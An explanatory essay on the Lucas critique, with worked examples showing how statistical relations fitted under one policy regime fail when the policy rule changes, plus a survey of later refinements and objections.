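# The Lucas critique and why behavior measured in one environment shifts when the environment changes

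## The problem Lucas set out to solve

The Lucas critique is an argument from economics about why records of past behavior can mislead anyone who plans to change a policy. A standard example is the gold depository at Fort Knox, Kentucky, which nobody has ever robbed. The U.S. Mint's *Fort Knox Bullion Depository* puts the holding at 147.3 million ounces, worth roughly 590 billion dollars at 4,000 dollars an ounce. Suppose a statistician regresses the number of robberies each year on the guard budget. Because the number of robberies is always zero, the estimated effect of the guards is also zero, which suggests that dismissing them would save money without causing any robberies. That conclusion is wrong even though the data are accurate, because the guards are the reason thieves stay away.

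The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people decide what to do partly by forecasting the policies they will face, so when a government changes the rule behind its policies, people change their behavior too. A statistical relation that held under the old rule therefore does not reliably predict what will happen under the new one.

The record contains no year without guards, but observations without guards would not by themselves fix the statistician's prediction. If every guard called in sick on a few random nights, nobody outside knew, and nothing happened, the statistician would have observations at zero guards. They would still be useless for predicting what follows an announcement that the guards are leaving for good, because thieves cannot react to an empty post they do not know about.

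Economists call the rule that generates a policy, or more broadly the rest of an agent's environment, a *regime*. The sick night was a new value under the old regime, while the announced withdrawal is a new regime. A *decision rule* maps what an agent observes to what it does. In this example, it maps what a thief sees of the guards to whether the thief makes an attempt. The statistician's regression is a *reduced-form relation*, which is fitted to observed data without modelling the decisions that produce the data. Those decisions depend on such things as how much thieves want gold, how much they dread prison and how fast anyone can drill through a vault door. An analyst who assumes that these stay the same when the regime changes is treating them as *structural* (or deep) *parameters*. *Invariance* means that a relation stays the same under a stated set of changes. The set matters because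 a relation can hold after the guards get a pay rise but fail after they are dismissed.

The economist James Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, notes that "structural" originally described a relation invariant to a class of policy interventions, but economists now mostly use it for any explicit, fully parameterized model. The older sense matters here because a model can spell out everybody's preferences in equations and still contain parameters that change when policy does.

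The remaining term is *rational expectations*, John Muth's 1961 assumption that agents' forecasts match the true probabilities generated by the regime they live in. If a thief with rational expectations puts the chance of capture at 99 percent, about 99 in 100 such attempts end in capture. This is a strong assumption, but Lucas did not suppose that people instantly work out a new policy. He held that an outside analyst can predict people's responses only when the analyst and the people share a view of what they are all trying to forecast. This is most plausible when the government follows a fixed, fairly simple rule that everyone knows.

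### Policy evaluation with fixed parameters

Lucas was attacking a specific practice. By the 1960s economists had built large econometric models, systems of equations that they fitted to national statistics on output, prices, wages, investment and so on, and governments took advice from simulations of them. Lucas compressed all these models into one line:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

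Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$. The vector $x_t$ contains the outside forces that act on it, including government instruments such as tax rates and the money supply. $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, independent across periods. $F$ is a set of equations whose form the modeler picks in advance, and $\theta$ is the list of numbers in those equations, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend.

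Evaluating a policy was then close to mechanical. The modeler estimated $\theta$ from past data, wrote the policy as a path for future values of $x$ (a tax cut of a certain size for the next eight quarters, say), and fed that path into $F$ to simulate the future, holding $\theta$ at its estimate. To choose between policies, the modeler could compare average inflation and unemployment in each simulation, or score each one with a formula such as $\sum_t \beta^t u(y_t, x_t, \varepsilon_t)$, which sums a measure of social welfare $u$ over time and, with $\beta$ below one, gives later periods less weight. Lucas called this framework "the theory of economic policy", after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen.

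Economic theory played a limited role in this scheme. Theorists proposed forms for the consumption, investment and wage equations separately, and the behavior of the whole economy was simply the result of combining them. The idea of a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment could therefore gain wide acceptance even though, as Lucas complained, no theory of the whole economy included one.

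Under this scheme, if $\theta$ really is fixed, a model that forecasts next quarter well should also simulate policies well over twenty years, because both kinds of error shrink as the shocks $\varepsilon$ get smaller. The big models forecast well, at least by Lucas's account, so modelers seemed to have some reason to trust them on policy too.

Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting was unrelated to its success at evaluating policy, and his first evidence was what forecasters did. If the parameters $\theta$ were fixed, more data would always sharpen the estimate, and data from extreme years would help most. Yet forecasters rarely used the annual series for 1929 to 1946, which were readily available and cover the Depression and the war. They also kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered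 its intercept by the average error. According to Lucas, these intercept adjustments explain why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, one of the leading models of the time, were more accurate than forecasts from its published equations.

Lucas did not blame anyone for this, since it is sensible when $\theta$ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had just proposed a forecasting method that assumed such drift, with $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_{t+1}$, where $\eta$ is a new random step each period. If each step has variance $\sigma^2$, then $h$ periods of drift add $h\sigma^2$ to the uncertainty about $\theta$. This may be negligible for next quarter, but it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. So a model can forecast the near future very well and still be useless for predicting the long-run effect of a policy.

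Drift by itself might only mean that estimates from young models were still converging on the true $\theta$, and Lucas granted that some of it had other causes, such as technological change. But he thought that part of it was systematic. The equations in $F$ summarize the decision rules of households and firms, which depend on forecasts of $x$. When the government changes how it sets $x$, the forecasts change and the decision rules change with them, so $\theta$ shifts in response to the policy that the modeler is trying to evaluate. The standard method could not account for this because it treated $x$ as an arbitrary sequence, and nobody can work out a best plan for a future that follows no pattern.

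### The Phillips curve

The dispute mattered in practice because of one relation in these models, the one between unemployment and inflation. In 1958 A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, compared unemployment with the growth of money wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American price inflation and described it as a menu of choices. They guessed that stable prices in the United States would require 5 to 6 percent unemployment, and that getting unemployment down to 3 percent would mean inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. They also warned that the curve might shift over time, but the warning received less attention than the menu.

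The forecasting models could already accommodate such a curve. Lucas traced the first "wage-price sector" with a trade-off in it to a 1955 version of a model by Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger, and noted that the idea had persisted with little change since. Modelers simulated various hypothetical policies, plotted average inflation against average unemployment under each, and called the result a long-run Phillips curve. Lucas remarked that the belief that permanent inflation could produce a permanent boom had somehow gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone" of policy theory.

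Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, working separately in the late 1960s, argued that the menu would vanish if a government tried to order from it. Say inflation has run at 2 percent for years and wage contracts assume that it will continue. The government pushes it to 5 percent. Firms now sell at higher prices while paying wages set for the old ones, so labor is cheaper to them in real terms and they hire more people. At the next round of contracts workers ask for 5 percent. Real wages go back to where they were, unemployment does too, and the country is left with the inflation. In symbols,

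$$\pi = \pi^e - a(u - u^*)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, $u$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is what Friedman called its "natural rate", and $a$ is a positive number. Once people expect the inflation they get, $\pi^e = \pi$ and unemployment equals $u^*$, whether inflation is 2 percent or 20. A government can hold unemployment below $u^*$ only by surprising people again and again. If $a$ is 1 and people expect last year's inflation to continue, staying one point below $u^*$ adds a point to inflation every year.

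This rests on the old principle that doubling every price and wage changes nothing real. Economists tested Friedman and Phelps's hypothesis on most of the major econometric models by permanently raising inflation in a simulation and checking whether unemployment returned to its original level. In every reported case, the results contradicted the hypothesis. Lucas answered that these tests were irrelevant because the simulations held $\theta$ fixed. Since $\theta$ had the old expectations built into it, the simulations assumed what they were meant to test.

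The American record looked like this, in annual averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Year | Consumer price inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 1965 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Through the 1960s the economy moved along something like the curve of 1960: unemployment fell by almost half and inflation rose. In the 1970s the two went up together. By the old menu, unemployment of 8.5 percent should have bought stable prices or better, and in 1975 it came with inflation of 9.1 percent. Lucas, writing while this was going on, observed that the econometric Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation and had missed the adverse shift that came after it. (Oil prices also soared in 1973 and 1974, and economists still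 dispute how much of the decade the critique explains.)

David Glasner (2013) writes in *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (Uneasy Money) that Lucas's paper restated the Friedman-Phelps argument as one application of a more general principle. That seems right. Modelers could not answer the paper just by correcting how the wage equation handled inflation, because households also forecast their incomes and firms also forecast their taxes, so the consumption and investment equations were open to the same objection.

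### Autonomy and structure before 1976

Lucas did not present any of this as new. He defined a critique as "a paper which does not fully engage the vanity of its author", and wrote that almost everything in his could already be found, at least implicitly, in Friedman, Muth and, much earlier, Frank Knight. He added that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms.

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had done so in 1938, in a memorandum for a conference on Tinbergen's early models. His term was *autonomy*. His compatriot Trygve Haavelmo adopted it in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944) and explained it with the example of a car. If you drive a car on a flat, dry road and measure its top speed at each throttle position, the resulting relation may be accurate enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail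 as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo would say that the relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

Haavelmo made the idea more exact. The larger the part of the class of all conceivable economic structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous the relation is. When an analyst combines several relations into one, as in the throttle measurements, the result can never be more autonomous than the original relations, and is usually less so. Haavelmo insisted that autonomy is a matter of degree. Any set of relations might turn out to follow from a more basic set, and finding ones that will last is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". A speaker in the discussion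 printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* applied this to forecasting. Under a new economic regime, the link between past and future may be the value of some parameter, and need not be the average of one variable given another, which is what a regression estimates.

In a 1953 essay, Jacob Marschak asked when a forecaster can do without structural knowledge. According to Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, the answer depends on whether the policy has been tried before. If a government proposes a policy it has already run, the analyst can look up what happened last time and adjust for changed circumstances. If it proposes the same policy at a new level, the analyst has to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about how the policy's effects vary with its level. If nobody has tried the policy, the analyst needs structural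 knowledge to forecast its effects.

Marschak's example was a new sales tax, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Buyers in a market want $Q = 140 - 2P$ units and sellers offer $Q = 2P$, so they trade 70 units at a price of 35. With a 50 percent tax, buyers respond to the $1.5P$ they pay, so the market clears where $140 - 3P = 2P$. Sellers receive 28, buyers pay 42, and the quantity falls to 56. Someone who knew the two curves could have predicted this before anyone paid the tax, but not someone who knew only that the price tends to be near 35.

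The calculation depends on the tax reaching buyers as a higher price, which they have experienced before. Heckman stresses that knowing the structure is not enough without such a link between the new policy and past experience. If a government introduced random taxes in a market with no previous uncertainty, a forecaster could not predict the effect even with correct supply and demand curves. A forecaster rarely needs the whole structure, though. The demand curve is enough to calculate what an imposed price rise costs consumers. Heckman later gave the name Marschak's Maxim to this principle of assuming only what the question requires.

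Lucas added expectations. The sales-tax calculation holds the buyers' demand curve fixed, but if buyers think the tax will lapse in a year, those who can wait will do so, and this year's quantity will fall below 56. The 2 in the demand curve is then not structural, because it depends on how long buyers expect a price to last. Kevin Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, finds that economists largely neglected autonomy between Marschak's essay and Lucas's paper, and notes that Lucas credits Marschak but not Haavelmo.

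### Goodhart's law

People often confuse the critique with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a central bank notices that one kind of deposit tracks spending and caps the growth of that deposit, banks will steer customers into other kinds, and the deposit figures will stop tracking spending. Lucas's argument, unlike this one, doesn't require a proxy or pressure on it. When a government switches from permanent tax cuts to temporary ones, households save more of the money because it will not last, and the old spending equation fails, even though the government has targeted no statistic and households have nothing to gain by distorting one. A Goodhart failure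 can also occur without anybody changing their behavior. A school that hires the applicants with the highest scores on a noisy test will find them somewhat worse than their scores suggest, because part of each score was luck. Both ideas apply to Goodhart's own case, the control of the money supply, which is probably why people confuse them.

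## How an estimated relation breaks when the rule changes

Lucas replaced the one-line model with two equations, one for the government and one for everybody else:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

$G$ is the policy rule, which sets the government's instruments $x_t$ according to the state of the economy $y_t$ and random noise $\eta_t$. $\lambda$ contains the rule's parameters, such as how far the central bank raises interest rates for each extra point of inflation. A new regime is a new $\lambda$ or a new $G$. The second equation is the old model, except that $\theta$ now depends on $\lambda$. A change of rule therefore changes both the values of $x$ that people face, which the old method could simulate, and how people react to any given $x$, which the old method left out.

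A two-equation example from Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, shows the mechanism in its smallest form. To give it a made-up story, let $x_t$ be this year's crop subsidy, in dollars per acre above its normal level, and let $y_{t+1}$ be the extra land that farmers plant for next year, in thousands of acres. Farmers plant according to the subsidy they expect next year:

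$$y_{t+1} = \gamma E_t(x_{t+1}) + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \eta_{t+1}$$

Under this policy rule a fraction $\lambda$ of any rise survives into the following year. Farmers who know this expect $\lambda x_t$, so a statistician who regresses planting on the current subsidy finds a coefficient of $\theta = \gamma\lambda$. If $\gamma$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.9, then $\theta$ is 1.8, and a ten-dollar rise brings 18,000 extra acres. Suppose the legislature then adopts a rule under which only 30 percent of a rise survives. The old regression predicts 18,000 extra acres for a ten-dollar rise, but farmers plant only 6,000 because $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.3, even though $\gamma$, their willingness to plant for an expected dollar, has not changed.

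Lucas worked this out for consumption, investment and the Phillips curve, which were all standard parts of the large models.

### Consumption

Milton Friedman had proposed in 1957 that households spend a roughly fixed fraction $k$ of their *permanent income*. This is the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they actually expect. If $\beta$ is the weight a household puts on a dollar next year relative to a dollar now, then, leaving out random errors in spending,

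$$c_t = k\,y^p_t, \qquad y^p_t = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^i E_t(y_{t+i})$$

where $c_t$ is consumption and $y_t$ is now the household's income.

Nobody can observe the forecasts $E_t(y_{t+i})$, so a statistician needs a way to replace them with data. John Muth supplied one in 1960. Suppose that income has a lasting part, which moves up or down by a random step each year (a promotion, say), and a transitory part, such as a bonus, which is gone the year after. The household sees only the total. Muth showed that its best forecast is then the same for every future year, and is a weighted average of present and past income:

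$$E_t(y_{t+i}) = (1-\phi)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\phi^j y_{t-j} \qquad (i \geq 1)$$

The smoothing weight $\phi$ depends only on $R$, the variance of the lasting steps divided by the variance of the transitory part:

$$\phi = 1 + \frac{R}{2} - \sqrt{R\left(1+\frac{R}{4}\right)}$$

When $R$ is large, most changes in income persist, so $\phi$ is near 0 and the household relies almost entirely on its latest income. When $R$ is small, $\phi$ is near 1 and the household averages over many years. An $R$ of about 0.27 gives a $\phi$ of 0.6.

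Putting the forecast into the definition of permanent income gives an equation that the statistician can fit. The household already knows its current income, which carries a weight of $1-\beta$. The forecast is the same for all later years, and the weights on those years add up to $\beta$. So

$$c_t = k(1-\beta)\,y_t + k\beta(1-\phi)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\phi^j y_{t-j}$$

A statistician who observed this household for long enough would find this equation, from theory or by trial and error, and would use it to forecast the household's spending well.

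Suppose the government now announces that it will pay the household 1,000 dollars a year permanently. Let $k$ be 0.9, $\beta$ 0.95 and $\phi$ 0.6. Permanent income immediately rises by 1,000 dollars, and spending rises with it by 900. The statistician, following the standard method, adds 1,000 dollars a year to income in the fitted equation. In the $n$th year of the policy, the equation predicts a fraction $1-\beta\phi^n$ of the true response. This fraction is 43 percent (387 dollars) in the first year, then 66, 79, 88 and 93 percent over the next four years.

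The prediction lags because a rise in income during the sample was often temporary, and households had to wait to find out whether it would last. This time, the government has told them that it will. A household that hadn't heard of the policy and took the money for ordinary income would behave exactly as the fitted equation predicts.

Since the error fades in this case, it might seem that the equation is at least safe for the long run. Lucas ruled this out with a supplement that keeps growing. If the payment grows by 2 percent a year forever, a household that knows this spends partly out of the larger payments still to come. With the same $\beta$ and $\phi$, it spends $1.61k$ for each dollar of the current payment. The fitted equation contains only present and past payments, and its prediction settles at $0.97k$, or 60 percent of the truth. The ratio never improves, and the error in dollars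 grows along with the payment. (Lucas wrote that the forecast could end up on either side of the truth. His formulas actually make it too low for every growing supplement, because faster growth raises the true response and lowers the predicted one.)

The fitted equation errs in the opposite direction when everyone knows a payment will come only once. Such a payment raises permanent income by 5 percent of its value, so the household spends $0.05k$ per dollar, while the equation predicts $0.43k$ in the first year. In *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, Taylor (2013) applied this reasoning to the 2008 US tax rebates. In a regression on data from January 2000 to October 2008, spending rose at first by about 5 cents per dollar of rebate and by 21 cents per dollar of other disposable income. The difference is in the expected direction, but the rebate estimate is imprecise and compatible with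 anything from no effect to about 15 cents.

Policy can also change $\phi$ itself. Suppose the government adds a random amount, averaging zero, to each year's income. Average consumption does not change, and the fitted equation predicts this correctly. But income now contains more transitory noise, so $R$ falls and $\phi$ rises. (Lucas writes that this weight falls, which contradicts the formula in his footnote.) If the transitory variance doubles, $\phi$ rises from 0.6 to about 0.7, and the household's first response to an unexplained extra dollar drops from $0.43k$ to $0.34k$. The statistician, still using 0.6, predicts larger swings in consumption than will occur, and the error does not go away with time.

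### The investment tax credit

In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment. Lucas considered their work conditional forecasting at its best, but they implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. This assumption matters for an investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. A government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

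To see how much difference this makes, take a machine with a price of 1. A firm that buys it this year pays $1-\psi_t$, where $\psi_t$ is the rate of the credit. Next year the firm has whatever the machine earned, plus the part that has not worn out, $1-\delta$. That part is worth only $1-\psi_{t+1}$ per unit, because a buyer could get new equipment at that price. If the cost of capital is $r$, the purchase breaks even when the machine earns

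$$m_t = (1+r)(1-\psi_t) - (1-\delta)(1-E_t\psi_{t+1})$$

(This omits the tax on profits, which multiplies the effect of the credit by the same factor under every rule.) In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in $m_t$. A credit this year lowers $m_t$, but an expected credit next year raises it, because firms do better to wait for the discount.

Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random. In a year without it, firms know that it will appear next year with probability $q$. In a year with it, they know that it will continue with probability $p$. The difference in $m_t$ between a year without the credit and a year with it is then

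$$\psi\,[\,1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)\,]$$

Hall and Jorgenson's assumption corresponds to $q = 0$ and $p = 1$, which reduces the bracket to $r+\delta$. With Lucas's values of 0.14 for $r$ and 0.15 for $\delta$, and a 10 percent credit on a machine priced at 100 dollars, the break-even earnings are:

| Rule for the credit | Year without credit | Year with credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, then permanent | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
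| On for one year after five years off, on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| Frequent, but always gone after a year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

When introduced, a frequent, transitory investment tax credit has about 7 times the effect of a permanent one, and a credit in force about one year in six has about 4.5 times the effect. A statistician who treated the one-in-six credit as permanent would miss more than three-quarters of the extra investment, even with perfect estimates of everything else.

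These ratios compare good years with bad years under a single rule. They do not measure what happens when a country that has never had a credit adopts one of these rules. Even while the credit is off, the prospect of it raises break-even earnings, from 29.0 to 30.7 dollars in the one-in-six case, because a machine bought now may lose value later. The ratios also assume that firms adjust their whole stock of capital within a year. Lucas thought slower adjustment would make the ratios somewhat smaller. He still expected the true stimulus to be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's estimates implied, so the correction strengthens the case for the policy in this example.

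### Inflation and output

For the Phillips curve, Lucas needed a reason why inflation should affect output at all. He supposed that suppliers sell the same good in many separate markets, and that each supplier sees the price in its own market before it can learn the general price level. In logarithms, the price in market $i$ is

$$p_{it} = p_t + z_{it}$$

where $p_t$ is the general price level and $z_{it}$ is a local component with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Suppliers want to produce more when their own price has risen relative to other prices, and have no reason to when all prices have risen together. They can't tell which has happened. What they do know, from the past, is that the general level should be about $\bar{p}_t$, give or take an error with variance $\sigma^2$.

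The best a supplier can do is to divide any surprise in its own price according to the two variances. It puts a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ down to the general level and the remaining share, $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, down to local conditions. If $h$ is the percentage by which it raises output for each percent that it believes to be local, then averaging over all markets, where the local components cancel out, gives total output $Q_t$ (again in logarithms) as

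$$Q_t = Q^* + h\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(p_t - \bar{p}_t)$$

where $Q^*$ is normal output.

Lucas expected $h$ to be fairly stable, since it reflects such things as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for $\tau^2$ to vary systematically with policy. But $\sigma^2$ depends directly on how erratic policy is. Take an $h$ of 1 and local price differences with a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the general price level has a standard deviation of 1 percent around what people expected, a 1 percent surprise raises output by 0.8 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 percent the same surprise yields 0.5 percent, and with 4 percent it yields 0.2. The more often a government uses surprise inflation, the more readily suppliers put a high price down to inflation, and the flatter the response of output becomes.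 (Lucas had already used this prediction to test the theory across countries.)

Raising average inflation does even less for output. Suppose that inflation varies randomly around an average of $\bar{\pi}$, so that people expect $\bar{\pi}$ each year. Writing $S$ for the slope in the equation above and $\pi_t$ for actual inflation,

$$Q_t = Q^* - S\bar{\pi} + S\pi_t$$

While $\bar{\pi}$ and $\sigma^2$ stay the same, a statistician will see a stable trade-off between inflation and output. With $S$ at 0.5 and average inflation at 2 percent, the intercept is 1 percent below normal output, and output is 1 percent above normal in years of 4 percent inflation. A government that thinks it can rely on this trade-off may decide to have 4 percent inflation every year. Once people expect this, the intercept drops to 2 percent below normal, and average output is back where it started. If inflation also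 becomes more erratic, $S$ shrinks too, and an inflation surprise then raises output by less.

In this version of the model, adding past inflation to the regression would not improve its fit, so the statistician would get no hint that expectations matter. The regression is still misleading when past inflation does improve the fit. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of each year's inflation carries over to the next. Suppliers take this into account, and the fitted equation then has a coefficient of $S$ on current inflation and $-S\rho$ on last year's. Economists calculated the "long-run" trade-off by adding such coefficients, which here gives $S(1-\rho)$. With $S$ at 0.5 and $\rho$ at 0.8, the result is 0.1, which looks like a small but permanent gain in output for each point of inflation. The model rules out any such gain by construction. This is why Lucas dismissed the tests of Friedman and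 Phelps's hypothesis.

### Why accurate forecasts are no evidence

Each fitted equation in these examples describes its own regime correctly and would keep forecasting well for as long as that regime lasted. The accuracy of a forecast is evidence about the value of $\theta$ at the current $\lambda$, but evaluating a new policy requires $\theta$ at a different $\lambda$.

A better fit doesn't help. Suppose that farmers in a neighboring country are short of cash and plant 1.8 thousand acres for every dollar of subsidy they receive this year, without considering next year. Both countries have the same subsidy rule, with $\lambda$ at 0.9. A statistician would then fit the same equation in both, with the same errors, and could not tell the countries apart even with another century of data. After $\lambda$ changes to 0.3, the coefficient falls to 0.6 in the original country and stays at 1.8 in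 the neighboring one. To predict which will happen, the statistician needs data from another regime or outside knowledge of how the farmers decide. Economists who responded to Lucas by modelling the decision-makers themselves were trying to supply that knowledge.

Lucas rejected the defense that, because behavior changes slowly, an old model that forecasts well should remain roughly right for the first few quarters of a new policy. First, some policies change behavior immediately. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households cut their saving more than their spending, so the relation between spending and after-tax income shifts in the same quarter. Second, even when behavior changes slowly, the later harm from that change is part of the policy's effect. A government that looks only at the next few quarters will count the boom from an inflation but leave out the worse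 trade-off that follows.

A model's forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to the critique. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* argues that large, unforeseen shifts throw off a model's predictions without necessarily making it useless for policy analysis. If a drought cuts planting by 50,000 acres, every forecast from the subsidy equation will be badly wrong that year, but the effect of a further dollar of subsidy may be unchanged.

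### Why people have to know the rule

An analyst who knows the function $\theta(\lambda)$ still can't use it without knowing which $\lambda$ people believe is in effect. A clear announcement makes this known, as with the permanent supplement. If a government instead changes its policy rule through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn of the change gradually, and at first they may notice only that policy has become noisier. Lucas thought that behavior would then shift unsystematically, in a way no econometrician could predict.

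The ratios of 7 and 4.5 in Lucas's tax example are for imaginary credits that follow rules known to every firm. To measure the effect of the credit that the United States introduced in 1962, an economist would have to find out what rule firms thought it followed, and they had never seen such a credit before. Lucas considered this difficult and perhaps impossible.

The economist Franklin Fisher had observed that a government may be able to fool people some of the time, even if it cannot fool all of them all of the time. Lucas agreed, but answered that this did not support the old method, because if it is unclear what deceived households expect, there is no reason to think that the fitted equation captures it. His answer holds for households that notice something odd and have to guess what it means. Households that notice nothing will keep to the old equation, but a government cannot easily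 know in advance when they will start to notice.

This is also why Lucas preferred policy by fixed rules. He argued that nobody could show from data that a capable official's judgment gives better results than rules, because an official who follows no stated pattern leaves the analyst with no $\lambda$ to put into $\theta(\lambda)$. He did not claim that rules give better results, and said that no theory excluded the opposite. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

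### Which premises the argument needs

Lucas summarized his paper in one syllogism. Econometric models consist of people's optimal decision rules, and those rules vary systematically with the behavior of the series that matter to their decisions. Any change in policy will therefore systematically alter the structure of the models.

A policy change alters an estimated relation only if it changes something that people forecast and that affects what they do, so Lucas's "any" is too strong, even for his own examples. Households that spend each paycheck as it arrives will keep the same spending equation under every tax policy, as long as they continue to spend that way. The cash-strapped farmers are another exception.

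The conclusion does not require people to optimize. The subsidy equation breaks if farmers' expectations respond at all to how long subsidies actually last. If farmers give the old and new rules even odds after the switch from 0.9 to 0.3, they expect 60 percent of a rise to survive, and $\theta$ is 1.2, between the old 1.8 and the eventual 0.6. The old coefficient is then still 50 percent too high. The equation would hold only if farmers used a fixed rule of thumb and never revised it, however much money it lost them.

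*Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique* examines a case between these extremes. People in its model do not know the true process, so they forecast by simple smoothing, as in the consumption example, but they choose the smoothing weight that works best. The critique still applies for a range of processes, because a change in monetary policy changes the best weight. It does not apply in regimes where a small policy change leaves that weight unchanged.

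A fitted relation can break whether or not people fully understand the new policy. Their understanding matters when economists calculate the relation that will replace it. Lucas's claim that the old simulations are unreliable therefore rests on much weaker assumptions than his claim that economists can predict the effects of a new rule.

#### When people expect the rules to change

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon applied the critique to Lucas's own method. They argued that if people are rational and rules sometimes change, people should already allow for that possibility. But Lucas treated each rule change as a surprise and assumed the new rule would last forever.

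Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, illustrates the consequence with a model of engineering students. Enrollment falls when studying costs more this year and rises when people expect it to cost more next year, because they then have a reason not to wait. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an extra $1,000 this year reduces enrollment by 10,000, and an extra $1,000 expected next year raises it by 6,000. If the cost had always been $1,000 higher, enrollment would be 4,000 lower. Now suppose the normal cost can change, and everyone knows that half of any change fades by the following year. If it rises by $1,000, people expect only $500 of the increase to remain next year, so enrollment falls by 7,000. Grossman objects that Lucas and Thomas Sargent used the first kind of comparison, between two worlds whose conditions never change, to forecast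 a change within one world where conditions can change.

Sargent and Neil Wallace had seen the problem by 1976 but were reluctant to pursue it. They wrote that if people foresee even the process by which rules change, the policymaker seems to have no freedom left, and economists have nobody to advise.

Marcellino and Salmon take the objection further, arguing that a decision rule people must revise when policy changes was never fully optimal, so the syllogism contradicts its own premise that people follow optimal rules. They add that people may prefer robust rules, which work tolerably well under many policies. Like the rules engineers build into controllers, these respond to the gap between the current position and the desired one. For example, a household that closes a tenth of the gap between its savings and its target each month doesn't need to know anything about the tax regime. Its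 rule would stay the same when the regime changed, at least within some range.

Marcellino and Salmon acknowledge that whether people behave like this is an empirical question. Their logical point about optimality seems less damaging than it sounds. Farmers who foresee that the subsidy rule might change have a complete decision rule that includes the current regime as one of its inputs, and this complete rule may never change. But a statistician with data from only one regime cannot see that input and will fit a relation without it. When the regime changes, the relation shifts, just as Lucas predicted. The objection does show that the analyst has to ask how long people expect a new rule to last.

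#### When people learn slowly

In *Modest policy interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha model people who must infer which regime they are in. The money supply grows by about 3 percent a year under one regime, which lasts 30 years on average, and 13 percent under the other, which lasts 10. People know these growth rates and average durations, but they see only the monthly growth of money, which they use to update their estimate of the current regime.

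Leeper and Zha start in the low-growth regime, with people 98 percent sure they are in it, and have the central bank add extra money. They separate the direct effect, which a model fitted to the low-growth regime would predict, from the effect of people changing their minds about the regime. Lucas was concerned with the second. The table gives both effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect that ordinary policy shocks would produce.

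| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Small shock every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Half as large, every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Same total as the first row, all in 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| As the first row, but the high-growth regime lasts only 1 year on average | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| As the first row, but with regimes of 6.4 and 9.4 percent growth | 3.32 | −0.06 |

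In the first row, each shock is two-thirds of the usual size, so no single month looks strange. But after four years, people see a 4 percent chance that they are still in the low-growth regime, and this change in beliefs cancels the entire output gain that the fitted model predicts. When the central bank creates the same amount of money in four very large bursts, people quickly conclude that the regime has changed, then change their minds again once the bursts stop. In this case, the fitted model is badly wrong for a few months but nearly right after four years.

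For this reason Leeper and Zha conclude that a small, persistent change is more likely to upset a fitted model than a large, brief one. They call an intervention *modest* if its direct effect is well within two standard deviations of what the current regime normally produces, because people then have little reason to suspect a new regime. An immodest intervention need not break the model, as the last row shows. Leeper and Zha based the regimes there on American data, in which money growth was more erratic and less persistent under the high-growth regime. A long run of small, steady shocks does not look like that regime, so people go on believing in the low-growth one. The people in the model know both possible regimes in advance and only have to tell them apart. A real public facing a rule it has never seen might learn much more slowly, or reach the wrong conclusion.

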